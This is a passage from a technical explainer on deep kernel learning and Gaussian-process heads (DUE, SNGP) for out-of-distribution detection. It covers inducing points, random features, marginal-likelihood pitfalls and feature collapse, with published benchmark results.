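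Neither method could handle more than a few thousand training points. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) named the approach in *Deep Kernel Learning* and removed this limit for regression. They placed reference points on a regular grid in feature space and interpolated between them, which made the amount of computation proportional to the number of training points, and trained on as many as 2 million examples. But a grid with ten points per side has 100 points in two dimensions and $10^{640}$ in 640 dimensions, so their networks for tabular data ended in only two features.

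*Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to classification. Its method, SV-DKL, uses as many features as there are classes, puts a separate GP on each feature so that every grid is one-dimensional, and mixes the GP outputs with a learned matrix. Training starts from a network with a softmax head and continues with large batches (5,000 for images). On CIFAR-10, SV-DKL raised a small convolutional network's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.0% and a ResNet-20's from 90.1% to 91.0%.

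*Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) describes GPDNN, which lets the reference points move freely but first reduces the features to 25 dimensions. The paper tests it on adversarial images and transfer to new domains. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that earlier work on deep kernels had mostly measured accuracy and adversarial robustness, which left OOD detection largely untested.

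### Why exact inference is impractical

An exact GP compares every training point with every other. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes in double precision. The equations are usually solved with a Cholesky decomposition, which takes about $N^3/3$ operations, or $4 \times 10^{13}$. That might be feasible once, on fixed features, but in deep kernel learning the features and the matrix change at every training step, so the decomposition has to be repeated. Each test input then takes a further $N$ operations for the mean and $N^2$ for the variance.

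Minibatches don't solve the problem directly. The marginal likelihood of a GP depends on the whole kernel matrix and isn't a sum over training examples, so a small batch doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the likelihood's gradient.

Classification adds a difficulty that arises even with little data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the labels. If both are Gaussian, the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean and variance have closed formulas. With a Gaussian prior and a softmax likelihood, the posterior is not Gaussian and has no such formulas. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) notes that classification therefore always requires an approximation.

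### Inducing points and the ELBO

Inducing points are $M$ locations in feature space that stand in for the training set. For each class $c$, the model keeps an approximate Gaussian distribution over the function's values at these locations, with mean $m_c$ and covariance $S_c$. Let $k_Z$ be the vector of kernel values between a new feature vector $z$ and the inducing points, and $K_{ZZ}$ the matrix of kernel values among them. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the function value at $z$ has

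$$\text{mean}_c = k_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1} m_c, \qquad \text{variance}_c = 1 - k_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,(K_{ZZ} - S_c)\,K_{ZZ}^{-1} k_Z$$

With one inducing point and $S_c = 0.1$, the variance is 0.1 at the point itself, 0.67 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away. Far from every inducing point, $k_Z$ approaches zero, so the prediction approaches the prior.

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log marginal likelihood:

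$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\big] \;-\; \sum_c \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u_c)\,\Vert\,p(u_c)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ holds the class function values at example $i$, $u_c$ holds those of class $c$ at the inducing points, $p$ is the prior and $q$ the approximation. The first sum is high when the sampled functions give the correct labels a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so the bound tightens as $q$ gets closer to that posterior.

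The ELBO gets around both obstacles. Its first term is a sum over examples, so the sum over a batch of $B$ examples, multiplied by $N/B$, gives an unbiased estimate. The softmax expectation still has no closed form, but we can estimate it by sampling function values, and one sample per example was enough in the SV-DKL experiments. The only matrix to invert is $M$ by $M$.

### DUE step by step

DUE combines free inducing points with the normalized residual network described earlier. The training procedure is:

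1. Pass 1,000 random training examples through the untrained network and collect their features.
2. Run k-means, a clustering algorithm, on these features with $M$ clusters, and use the cluster centres as the initial inducing points.
3. Set the initial length scale to the average Euclidean distance between the 1,000 feature vectors, taken over all pairs.
4. Set each $m_c$ to zero and each $S_c$ to the identity matrix.
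5. For each minibatch, apply spectral normalization, compute the features and the GP's predictions, and take one gradient step on the ELBO. This step updates the network weights, the inducing points, $m_c$, $S_c$ and the length scale together.

The third step is easy to overlook. If typical features are 10 apart and the length scale is 1, their kernel value is $e^{-50}$, so almost every example has almost no correlation with any inducing point and the gradients vanish. A length scale of 10 raises the value to 0.61.

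At test time, DUE draws 32 samples of the function values, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. This needs only one pass through the network. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average, so an ambiguous input can score as high as an unfamiliar one. DUE learns a constant prior mean for each class. The predicted probabilities far from the training data are uniform only if these constants and the kernel settings are the same for every class.

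DUE needs few inducing points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.6% with 10 inducing points and 95.5% with 1,000, and the negative log likelihood fell only from 0.187 to 0.180. With 10, DUE has no more reference points than DUQ has centroids, so it makes little use of a GP's ability to represent scattered classes, presumably because the network has already made each class compact. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared these settings only on in-distribution images, so extra inducing points might still matter for OOD detection.

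### SNGP step by step

SNGP approximates the kernel itself. It maps the features to $R$ random Fourier features, usually 1,024:

$$\phi(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{R}}\,\cos(Wz + b)$$

The entries of $W$ are standard normal, and those of $b$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Averaged over these draws, $\phi(z)^\top \phi(z')$ equals the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. Dividing $W$ by $\ell$ gives a length scale of $\ell$. With 1,024 features, the typical error is about 0.03 for distant points. The GP then becomes a linear model with logit $\phi(z)^\top \beta_c$ for class $c$ and a standard normal prior on the weights $\beta_c$.

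The softmax still rules out an exact posterior, so SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma_c$, comes from the curvature of the log posterior at that point:

$$\Sigma_c^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ic}\,(1 - p_{ic})\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for training example $i$. The procedure is:

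1. Draw $W$ and $b$ once and freeze them.
2. Train the extractor and the weights $\beta_c$ by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, with spectral normalization after each step.
3. In the final epoch, start each precision matrix at the identity and add the term for every training example.
4. Invert the matrices.
5. For a new input, compute $\phi(z)$, the mean logits $\phi(z)^\top\beta_c$ and the variances $\phi(z)^\top \Sigma_c\, \phi(z)$. Sample logits from these Gaussians, apply the softmax to each sample and average.

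This is easier to add to an existing training script than DUE because the loss stays the same and computing the covariance requires only sums, but several details need care.

The factor $p(1-p)$ gives confident examples little weight. Suppose 5,000 examples of a class share the same $\phi$, which has length 1. If the network gives each a probability of 0.999, the variance at $\phi$ is 0.17. If further training raises the probability to 0.9999, the variance rises to 0.67, close to the value of 1 for unfamiliar inputs. The versions of SNGP in TensorFlow's tutorial and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) instead use one covariance matrix for all classes, so an example's weight can't depend on the class. Sharing the matrix also saves memory. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 random features, separate matrices would hold about a billion numbers instead of about a million.

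In their experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the sum in step 3 with a moving average over minibatches. By their formula, this average approaches the contribution of a typical batch rather than the sum over the training set, so the variance comes out too large. The discount factor $m$ multiplies the new batch in the paper but the old average in the supplement, so using the supplement's value of 0.999 in the paper's formula keeps almost nothing but the last batch. The exact sum avoids both problems. TensorFlow's tutorial uses it and resets the matrix at the start of each epoch.

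The identity matrix in the formula can be multiplied by a factor $s$, called the ridge, which limits the variance to about $1/s$. The size of $s$ therefore determines how much the variance affects the probabilities. A common shortcut is to divide each logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma^2/8}$, where $\sigma^2$ is its variance, instead of sampling in step 5. For two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence before this adjustment is 0.982. A variance of 1 lowers it only to 0.967, while a variance of 1,000 lowers it to 0.55. The original experiments used $s = 0.001$ and Hofman and colleagues used $s = 1$, so it is worth checking the size of the variance on some obviously unfamiliar inputs before relying on the adjusted probabilities.

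Liu and colleagues also applied layer normalization to the features before the GP. This rescales every feature vector to the same spread, so $z$ and $10z$ become identical. It therefore undoes some of the distance preservation that spectral normalization is meant to provide. They report that performance was not sensitive to this choice.

### A thousand points and a million

With random features, the variance shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, even in regions without data. This is because each class function has a fixed number of unknown weights, and enough data determines all of them, which fixes the function everywhere. With inducing points, the variance far from those points can't shrink in this way, because $k_Z$ is close to zero there however large the dataset is.

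Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this with one-dimensional regression, leaving a gap in the data between −3 and 3. After training on 1,000 points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. After training on a million, its uncertainty in the gap was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where there was data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both datasets. An exact GP could handle only the smaller dataset, so there is no exact result to compare with for the larger one.

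It is less clear how much this matters for classifiers in practice. High-dimensional features may leave many of the random features' weights undetermined even after a million images. The factor $p(1-p)$ also slows the shrinkage of the variance, and using more random features delays it. But the variance on unfamiliar inputs could still collapse when SNGP is trained on a very large dataset, so it makes sense to check for this.

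### SNGP's original results

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP in 2020 with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout averages ten passes through one network with random units switched off.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
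|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.0 | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Softmax, normalized extractor | 96.0 | 0.025 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.0 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.832 | 27.1 |
| SNGP | 95.9 | 0.018 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6 | 0.010 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

SNGP detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the ensemble and took a sixth of the time, though it was 60% slower than softmax. The ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated. The plain softmax result on SVHN looks anomalous because it is lower than the one on CIFAR-100, which is normally the harder set. The normalized softmax network is a better baseline. The GP head gained 1.6 points over that baseline on SVHN and 4.6 on CIFAR-100.

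It is unclear how much of this gain came from the GP's variance, which doesn't appear in the OOD score. The score was $K / (K + \sum_c e^{g_c})$, where $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $K$ is the number of classes, so it is high when all the logits are low. With ten classes, it is 0.5 if every logit is 0, and about 0.0005 if one logit is 10 and the rest are 0. In their two-dimensional tests, Liu and colleagues found that the decision boundary affected the variance less than it affected the class probabilities, but they left a proper comparison of scores to later work.

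SNGP also worked on text. On the BERT intent-recognition test mentioned earlier, it had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.897 for softmax. Liu and colleagues normalized only one layer near the output in this test, because they judged that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well.

SNGP represents uncertainty only about the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it misses the uncertainty between quite different networks that fit the data equally well, which an ensemble can capture. In their longer 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues combine SNGP with ensembles and report that the benefits add up.

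### DUE's ablation and results

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether deep kernels need a distance constraint by training the two older methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 with different extractors. They trained all versions from scratch with DUE's settings, although both methods originally used pretraining. GPDNN with the constrained extractor is essentially DUE. The table gives the AUROC on SVHN, with accuracy in brackets.

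| Head | VGG-19, unconstrained | Wide-ResNet, normalized |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 (93.6%) | 0.959 (95.7%) |
| GPDNN | 0.876 (93.7%) | 0.958 (95.6%) |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL classified well but distinguished house numbers from its training classes no better than chance. This illustrates how little we can learn about a model's uncertainty from its accuracy. It is weaker evidence for the constraint, because the architecture also changed. In the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues described earlier, switching from VGG-16 to an unnormalized Wide-ResNet raised the AUROC of plain softmax entropy on the same task from 85.8% to 94.4%, a gain about as large as GPDNN's here.

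The architecture can't fully explain SV-DKL's result, since GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same VGG-19. SV-DKL's grid-based head, or its effect on the features during training, must have contributed. A Wide-ResNet without normalization would have helped separate these effects.

With all methods using a Wide-ResNet, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.932 for softmax, 0.940 for both DUQ and SNGP, and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE's accuracy was 0.6 points lower than softmax's. SV-DKL with the constrained extractor did as well as DUE but took twice as long to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute DUE's lead over SNGP to inducing points. But DUE also constrains batch normalization, which SNGP does not. They also scored both methods by entropy, although Liu and colleagues had found that the logit-based score worked better for SNGP. So the comparison doesn't show which approximation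 is better for classifiers.

DUE also handles regression, which DUQ's loss does not allow. On a medical benchmark with about 750 cases, DUE predicted the effect of a treatment and referred the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert. Its error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred cases at random. An ensemble of five models had an error of 0.76 when referring by uncertainty and 1.14 when referring at random.

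### Recent uses and tests

SNGP is still in use, especially in medicine. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to classify white blood cells and tested it on six other collections of microscope images. SNGP's AUROC was between 0.971 and 1.000, and its accuracy was 0.3 points lower than the ordinary network's. The AUROC of the ordinary network's softmax confidence ranged from 0.386 to 0.957, so that network was more confident about some unrelated tissue than about blood cells. SNGP improved AUROC least on blood cells from another laboratory, from 0.957 to 0.981.

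When Meleti and Nirschl trained on amyloid plaques, deposits found in the brain, SNGP had an AUROC of only 0.448 on a second plaque collection with the same classes, slightly below softmax's 0.464. If the classifier works on the second collection, there is no reason to reject those images, so the low AUROC may not be a failure. They don't report the classifier's accuracy there.

In *Developing Distance-Aware, and Evident Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamic Physics-Constrained Neural Networks*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) put an SNGP head on a network that estimates the wear of rolling bearings, a regression task. They propose measuring distance awareness directly, by the linear correlation between a prediction's uncertainty and the input's distance from the training data. This is a useful check, but a GP's variance levels off after about three length scales, so even a perfect GP wouldn't reach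 a correlation of 1 on distant inputs.

A more demanding test compares the estimated uncertainty with its true value. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated the targets from known random functions, so they could calculate the true epistemic uncertainty. A version of SNGP that also estimates label noise had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this true uncertainty, among the best of 17 methods, while deep kernel learning without a distance constraint reached 0.38. The two methods also differ in how they approximate the GP.

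The same study provides cleaner evidence on normalization. Adding it to four other methods that derive their uncertainty from a single network's features raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11, while strong weight decay raised it by at most half as much. The networks were small regression models with at most four residual blocks, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained on white wines and used red wines as OOD data. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976 and deep kernel learning 0.867, but the Mahalanobis distance on the raw measurements, which needs no network, reached 0.982. They then restricted the test to red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. SNGP fell to 0.547 and deep kernel learning to 0.469, although a classifier trained on both colours could separate them with an AUROC of 0.954. An ordinary ensemble had the highest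 AUROC of the 17 methods, 0.666, because its members disagreed more about the red wines.

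## Why training by marginal likelihood is difficult

An ordinary Gaussian process has only a few settings to learn, such as the length scale and the noise variance, and maximising the marginal likelihood usually gives good values for them. Deep kernel learning uses the same criterion to train every weight of the network as well. When Wilson and colleagues named the method in 2015, they expected the marginal likelihood to limit the model's complexity without regularisation or cross-validation. In practice, the marginal likelihood is hard to compute from small batches of data, and a network that reaches a high value can predict worse than one trained on an ordinary loss.

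### The two terms

For regression with $N$ training points, kernel matrix $K$, labels $y$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert}_{\text{complexity}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y}_{\text{data fit}} \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The determinant in the complexity term measures how widely the prior spreads over possible label vectors. It shrinks when the points are strongly correlated, because their labels then vary together under the prior. The complexity term doesn't depend on the observed labels. The data-fit term is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the label vector to the prior mean, which is zero. It is very negative when the labels don't follow the correlations specified by the kernel.

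Two training points are enough to show how the terms interact. Suppose the signal variance (the kernel's value for a point and itself) is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The table gives each term except the constant, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), for two values of the correlation $\rho$ between the points.

| Term | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.01 | 1.61 |
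| Data fit, labels (1, 1) | −0.99 | −0.50 |
| Data fit, labels (1, −1) | −0.99 | −50.00 |
| Sum, labels (1, 1) | −1.00 | 1.11 |
| Sum, labels (1, −1) | −1.00 | −48.39 |

Raising the correlation improves the complexity term by 1.6 nats whatever the labels are. It also improves the data fit if the labels agree, but makes it much worse if they disagree. So with these fixed variances, maximizing the marginal likelihood correctly correlates points with similar labels and keeps the others apart.

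### Minibatches and long computation graphs

The correlation $\rho$ is defined for a pair of points. If we train on one point at a time, each batch has the marginal likelihood of a single Gaussian value with variance 1.01, which doesn't depend on $\rho$, so its gradient with respect to $\rho$ is zero. The true gradient at $\rho = 0$ is 0.98 for labels (1, 1) and −0.98 for labels (1, −1). The batch gradient is therefore biased as well as noisy, and averaging over more batches can't recover the true gradient because every batch contributes zero.

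Larger batches contain some pairs, but with 50,000 images in batches of 100, one pass through the data covers only about 0.2% of them. Training may still be useful. *Gaussian Process Inference Using Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) proves that, despite the bias, minibatch training of a Gaussian process (GP) converges to the true hyperparameters at a rate of one over the number of steps, up to an error that depends on the batch size. The theorem covers choosing a GP's hyperparameters, not fitting millions of network weights.

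The chain rule of probability splits the objective exactly: $\log p(y_1, y_2) = \log p(y_1) + \log p(y_2 \mid y_1)$. With labels (1, 1) and $\rho = 0.99$, the two terms are −0.50 and 1.61, which add up to the 1.11 in the table. A program could therefore predict each batch from the posterior given the earlier batches, add the log probability of its labels to a running total, and then update the posterior.

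The gradient is difficult to compute because the posterior after 499 batches depends on the features of all 499, which depend on the current network weights. Differentiating the prediction for the last batch therefore requires backpropagating through every earlier posterior update and forward pass. The weights also have to stay fixed for the whole epoch, so an epoch yields one gradient step instead of 500. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) conclude in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* that these long computation graphs make training at scale impossible.

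The evidence lower bound described in the previous section avoids this difficulty because its data term is a sum over examples. But as the bound gets tighter, its optimum gets closer to that of the marginal likelihood, and that optimum can be bad.

### Why the complexity term decides

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* explains the bad optimum with a short derivation. Let the signal variance $a$ be learnable, and write the covariance of the labels as $a(R + \nu I)$, where $R$ is the matrix of correlations and $\nu$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Then

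$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{N}{2}\log a - \tfrac12\log\lvert R+\nu I\rvert - \tfrac{1}{2a}\, y^\top (R+\nu I)^{-1} y + \text{const}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a^* = \tfrac{1}{N}\, y^\top (R+\nu I)^{-1} y$$

Substituting this value into the data-fit term leaves $-N/2$. The term therefore has the same value at the optimum for every kernel with a learnable signal variance, which nearly all GP models have. Any difference in marginal likelihood between two trained kernels must come from the complexity term, and correlating the points is one way to improve that term.

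The labels still matter because they enter the complexity term through $a^*$. In the two-point example with $\nu = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the best signal variance is 0.5 for labels (1, 1) and 50 for labels (1, −1). Compared with $\rho = 0$, the objective rises by 2.3 nats in the first case and falls by 2.3 in the second. The objective therefore still penalizes correlating two points with opposite labels, but now does so through the complexity term.

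The harm arises because the network can rearrange the points. Suppose it has memorised the training labels, and its single feature for each input is that input's label. The labels are then a linear function of the feature. A GP with a long length scale can fit this function while treating all the points as highly correlated, because it needs little more than an intercept and a slope. In each of the remaining $N-2$ directions, the only variance is the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which adds $\tfrac12\log(1/\sigma^2)$ to the complexity term. That is 2.3 nats per direction for a noise variance of 0.01 and 4.6 for 0.0001. With 200 training points, the total is about 460 or 910 nats.

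This score doesn't measure how well the model predicts new inputs, since the memorised feature can take any value between the training points. The GP will still be confident there, because many training points lie almost exactly on a line. An ordinary kernel can't do this because it can change the length scale but not move the points.

### From correlation to feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues connect this result to feature collapse. They propose that the marginal likelihood of a deep kernel can grow without limit if the extractor may map data points arbitrarily close together. In their informal proof, they take the data-fit term as fixed at $-N/2$. If two points have the same features, two rows of the kernel matrix are identical, so its determinant is zero. If the learned noise also goes to zero, the complexity term goes to infinity.

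The argument requires a condition that the proof omits, because $a^*$ depends on the labels. With labels (1, 1), the objective grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1 and the noise vanishes, but with labels (1, −1), the signal variance has to grow so fast that the objective falls without limit. Merging points therefore raises the objective only if the labels remain predictable from the features. A network flexible enough to memorise its training labels can meet this condition, so the conclusion still holds for the networks relevant here.

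The gain from merging points also depends on the noise. If the noise stays at 0.01 and the signal variance at 1, merging the two points completely instead of stopping at $\rho = 0.99$ adds only 0.34 nats. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that the noise usually can't be zero, and that a network's limited capacity keeps the marginal likelihood finite in practice.

The proposition also concerns training points, whereas an uncertainty score fails when unfamiliar inputs are mapped to features close to those of familiar ones. The objective contains no unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't directly reward this overlap. Ober's doctoral thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, gives the likely link between the two. A network that squeezes all its training data into a small region or onto a thin surface will tend to map other inputs there too, and the GP then treats them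 as close to the data.

### What carries over to classification

Both results hold only for regression with Gaussian noise. A softmax likelihood has no noise variance and no closed-form marginal likelihood, so the step that fixes the data-fit term at $-N/2$ does not apply. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extend their proposition to the evidence lower bound, arguing that the bound becomes tight with enough inducing points. The proof of tightness that Ober and colleagues cite covers Gaussian likelihoods and bounded inputs. For other likelihoods, they cite only experiments.

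For classifiers, the argument is by analogy. The expected log likelihood in the lower bound can't exceed zero, and a good network soon gets close to zero on well-separated classes. An ordinary softmax network then has little left to gain, but a deep kernel can still raise its objective by reducing the Kullback–Leibler penalty. This penalty contains the log determinant of the kernel matrix at the inducing points, so training still favours correlation after the model fits the labels.

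Ober and colleagues tested this on 5,000 handwritten digits, using full batches and starting every model from the same pretrained network. Training the network further with softmax did not hurt its test accuracy. Training it jointly with the GP reached a low loss but overfitted significantly. A GP on the frozen network had the highest loss of the three but the best test accuracy, by a small margin.

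### Small regression problems

The clearest demonstration comes from Ober and colleagues, who fitted three models to a one-dimensional dataset of 200 points: an ordinary GP, a deep kernel with a small network that ends in two features, and the same network trained on squared error. All training used the full dataset. The ordinary GP gave a smooth curve. The deep kernel gave a jagged one that extrapolated wildly, and it overfitted more than the plain network did.

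Five runs of the deep kernel from different starting points matched the theory. In each run, the data-fit term settled near −100, which is $-N/2$ for 200 points, and the runs differed mainly in their complexity terms. In the plotted fit, every pair of inputs was almost perfectly correlated under the kernel, while fits with less correlation had a worse marginal likelihood. Training was also unstable, with large spikes in the objective, and lowering the learning rate helped only a little.

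They then used five standard tabular datasets, with 20 random splits of each. The table shows the average log likelihood per test point, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary GP | Network, full batch | Network, minibatch | Deep kernel, full batch | Deep kernel, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.4 | −5.61 | −67.6 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.62 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
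| Kin40k | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.14 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

Minibatch training improved the deep kernel's test score on all five datasets but lowered the training objective on four of them. On Boston, the objective fell from 2.47 to 0.47 nats per point while the test score rose from −67.6 to −1.12. On these four datasets, a higher marginal likelihood went with worse predictions, whereas a criterion for choosing models should favor those that predict better.

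The results against ordinary networks are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. With full batches, the deep kernel had a worse test likelihood than the network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a better one on Boston and Kin40k. With minibatches, it beat the network on four datasets and the ordinary GP on three.

Two features of the set-up make it harder to isolate the effect of batch size. On Boston and Energy, the full-batch model was an exact GP and the minibatch model used 100 inducing points, so the approximation changed along with the batch size. On the larger datasets, the full-batch models took at most 8,000 steps. On Kin40k, the only dataset where full batches also gave the lower objective, the full-batch model may not have finished training.

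### Images and larger batches

For images, Ober and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with ten output features and 1,000 inducing points. The tasks were estimating age from the roughly 24,000 face photographs in UTKFace and classifying CIFAR-10 images. Training the deep kernel from scratch worked badly. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 63% accuracy, compared with 79% for the plain network, and with 50 features instead of ten it never did better than chance. DUE later trained from scratch with 640 features, so this failure isn't inherent in deep kernels. DUE computes its initial length scale from the features, which may partly explain its success.

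They therefore started from a trained network and compared three ways to continue: training the plain network further, training a GP on the frozen network, and training a GP while fine-tuning the network jointly. The table gives test log likelihoods averaged over three runs. "Augmented" means training used random crops and mirror images.

| Task | Batch size | Plain network | GP, frozen | GP, fine-tuned |
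|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 100 | −53.7 | −7.6 | −4.7 |
| Ages | 200 | −48.5 | −5.4 | −10.4 |
| Ages, augmented | 100 | −1.22 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Ages, augmented | 200 | −2.72 | −0.63 | −1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | −2.30 | −1.14 | −1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | −2.88 | −1.07 | −1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 100 | −0.90 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 500 | −1.38 | −0.67 | −0.84 |

Fine-tuning was at least slightly better than freezing in all four settings with batches of 100, but worse in all four with larger batches. The larger batch lowered the fine-tuned model's test likelihood in every setting and raised the training objective in all but CIFAR-10 without augmentation, where the objective was zero to two decimal places with both batch sizes. Some differences are within the noise, especially for ages without augmentation, where the frozen model's standard errors were 3.4 and 4.8.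 But the reversal is consistent across both classification and regression.

Ober and colleagues infer that minibatch noise regularizes deep kernels more strongly than it does ordinary networks. The table only partly supports this, because larger batches also hurt the plain network in three of the four settings, and with augmentation they hurt it more than they hurt the fine-tuned GP.

The plain network scores terribly on ages because its assumed noise level is too low. Its typical error, in units of the labels' standard deviation, was 0.04 on the training images and about 0.40 on the test images. If the training error is used as the noise level, a typical test error is ten times the noise level, which gives the reported log-likelihood of about −50. A noise level of 0.40, which one would have estimated from a small held-out set, gives about −0.5, better than any score for ages in the table.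 Much of the GP's apparent advantage on this task would disappear with that correction. The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned GPs doesn't depend on it in the same way, although both would probably gain from recalibration too.

These experiments show that training by marginal likelihood can harm predictions on familiar data, but none of them measured OOD detection. Van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that test likelihood can't reveal feature collapse because it uses only familiar inputs, so a deep kernel that does well in this table might still be useless for rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

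### Small batches, pretraining and freezing

How to train a deep kernel is still an open question. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) addresses the criticism about overfitting and lists training options, including pretraining and then freezing the network, training end to end, and using a conditional version of the marginal likelihood.

Small batches require no extra work, and the results above are good evidence that they help. Harrison and colleagues, who train a related kind of Bayesian last layer, also expected joint training to make the posterior too narrow, but found that minibatch noise prevented this. However, the batch size then becomes a setting to tune. Raising it from 100 to 500 may improve the training objective but make the model worse, so it has to be chosen using held-out data. Avoiding the need for held-out data is one of the main attractions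 of the marginal likelihood, and tuning the batch size gives that up.

On this evidence, the safest choice is to pretrain the feature extractor and then freeze it. Maximizing the marginal likelihood then tunes only the GP's own settings, which it does well, and leaves the features unchanged. This takes one ordinary training run and a short fit of the GP. Freezing solves the problem with the objective, but it preserves any feature collapse that the softmax training caused.

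Weight decay, the usual remedy for overfitting in networks, does little here. It shrinks the weights and therefore the features, but the kernel depends only on the ratio of feature distance to length scale. If both the features and the length scale shrink by half, every correlation stays the same. Ober's thesis gives this as the reason classical regularization is largely ineffective for deep kernels.

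### Averaging over the weights

Another remedy is to treat the network weights as uncertain too. The marginal likelihood guards against overfitting only in the quantities it averages over, and in deep kernel learning these are the functions, while the weights are optimized to a single best set. A fully Bayesian method samples many sets of weights from their posterior distribution and averages their predictions, so one set whose features fit the training data by chance has little influence.

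Ober and colleagues tried this on the 200-point problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws posterior samples by simulating a moving particle. The overfitting disappeared, even on a smaller subset of the points, and the uncertainty outside the data was larger than the ordinary GP's. But the discarded initial samples took about 200,000 gradient evaluations on the full dataset, which is infeasible for a large image classifier.

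For the image tasks, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to minibatch gradient steps so that the weights approximately sample the posterior. This adds little computation to training. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the deep kernel's test log likelihood was −1.11, barely better than the −1.13 of the fine-tuned version with small batches, and its accuracy was a point lower. On age prediction, SGLD raised the test log likelihood from −4.7 to 0.42 for the deep kernel and from about −50 to 0.39 for the plain network. The GP therefore made little difference on this task once the weights were averaged over.

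The experiment saved 50 sets of weights, and each prediction at test time requires a pass through all 50 networks. This removes the main advantage of these heads over an ensemble.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less compute, though it also needs several passes, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ober and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved the calibration of deep kernels. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no further improvement from using it on a deep kernel that already had a distance constraint.

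### Constraining distances

A bi-Lipschitz extractor limits how far the network can rearrange the points, which restricts selective correlation. The model can still correlate all the points, since a long length scale does that with any features. When the lower and upper distance factors are close, the deep kernel behaves more like an ordinary kernel, which fits the data poorly if it correlates points that have different labels.

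Constraining the extractor adds little to training time, and prediction still takes a single pass. It is also the only remedy here with direct evidence on OOD detection. That evidence comes from DUE's comparison of constrained and unconstrained extractors, which also changed the architecture. The theoretical guarantee is weak at the settings people use, as the section on training features explained. According to Ober's thesis, nobody has worked out exactly how the constraint changes the optimum, or whether deep kernels can fail in other ways once collapse is controlled.

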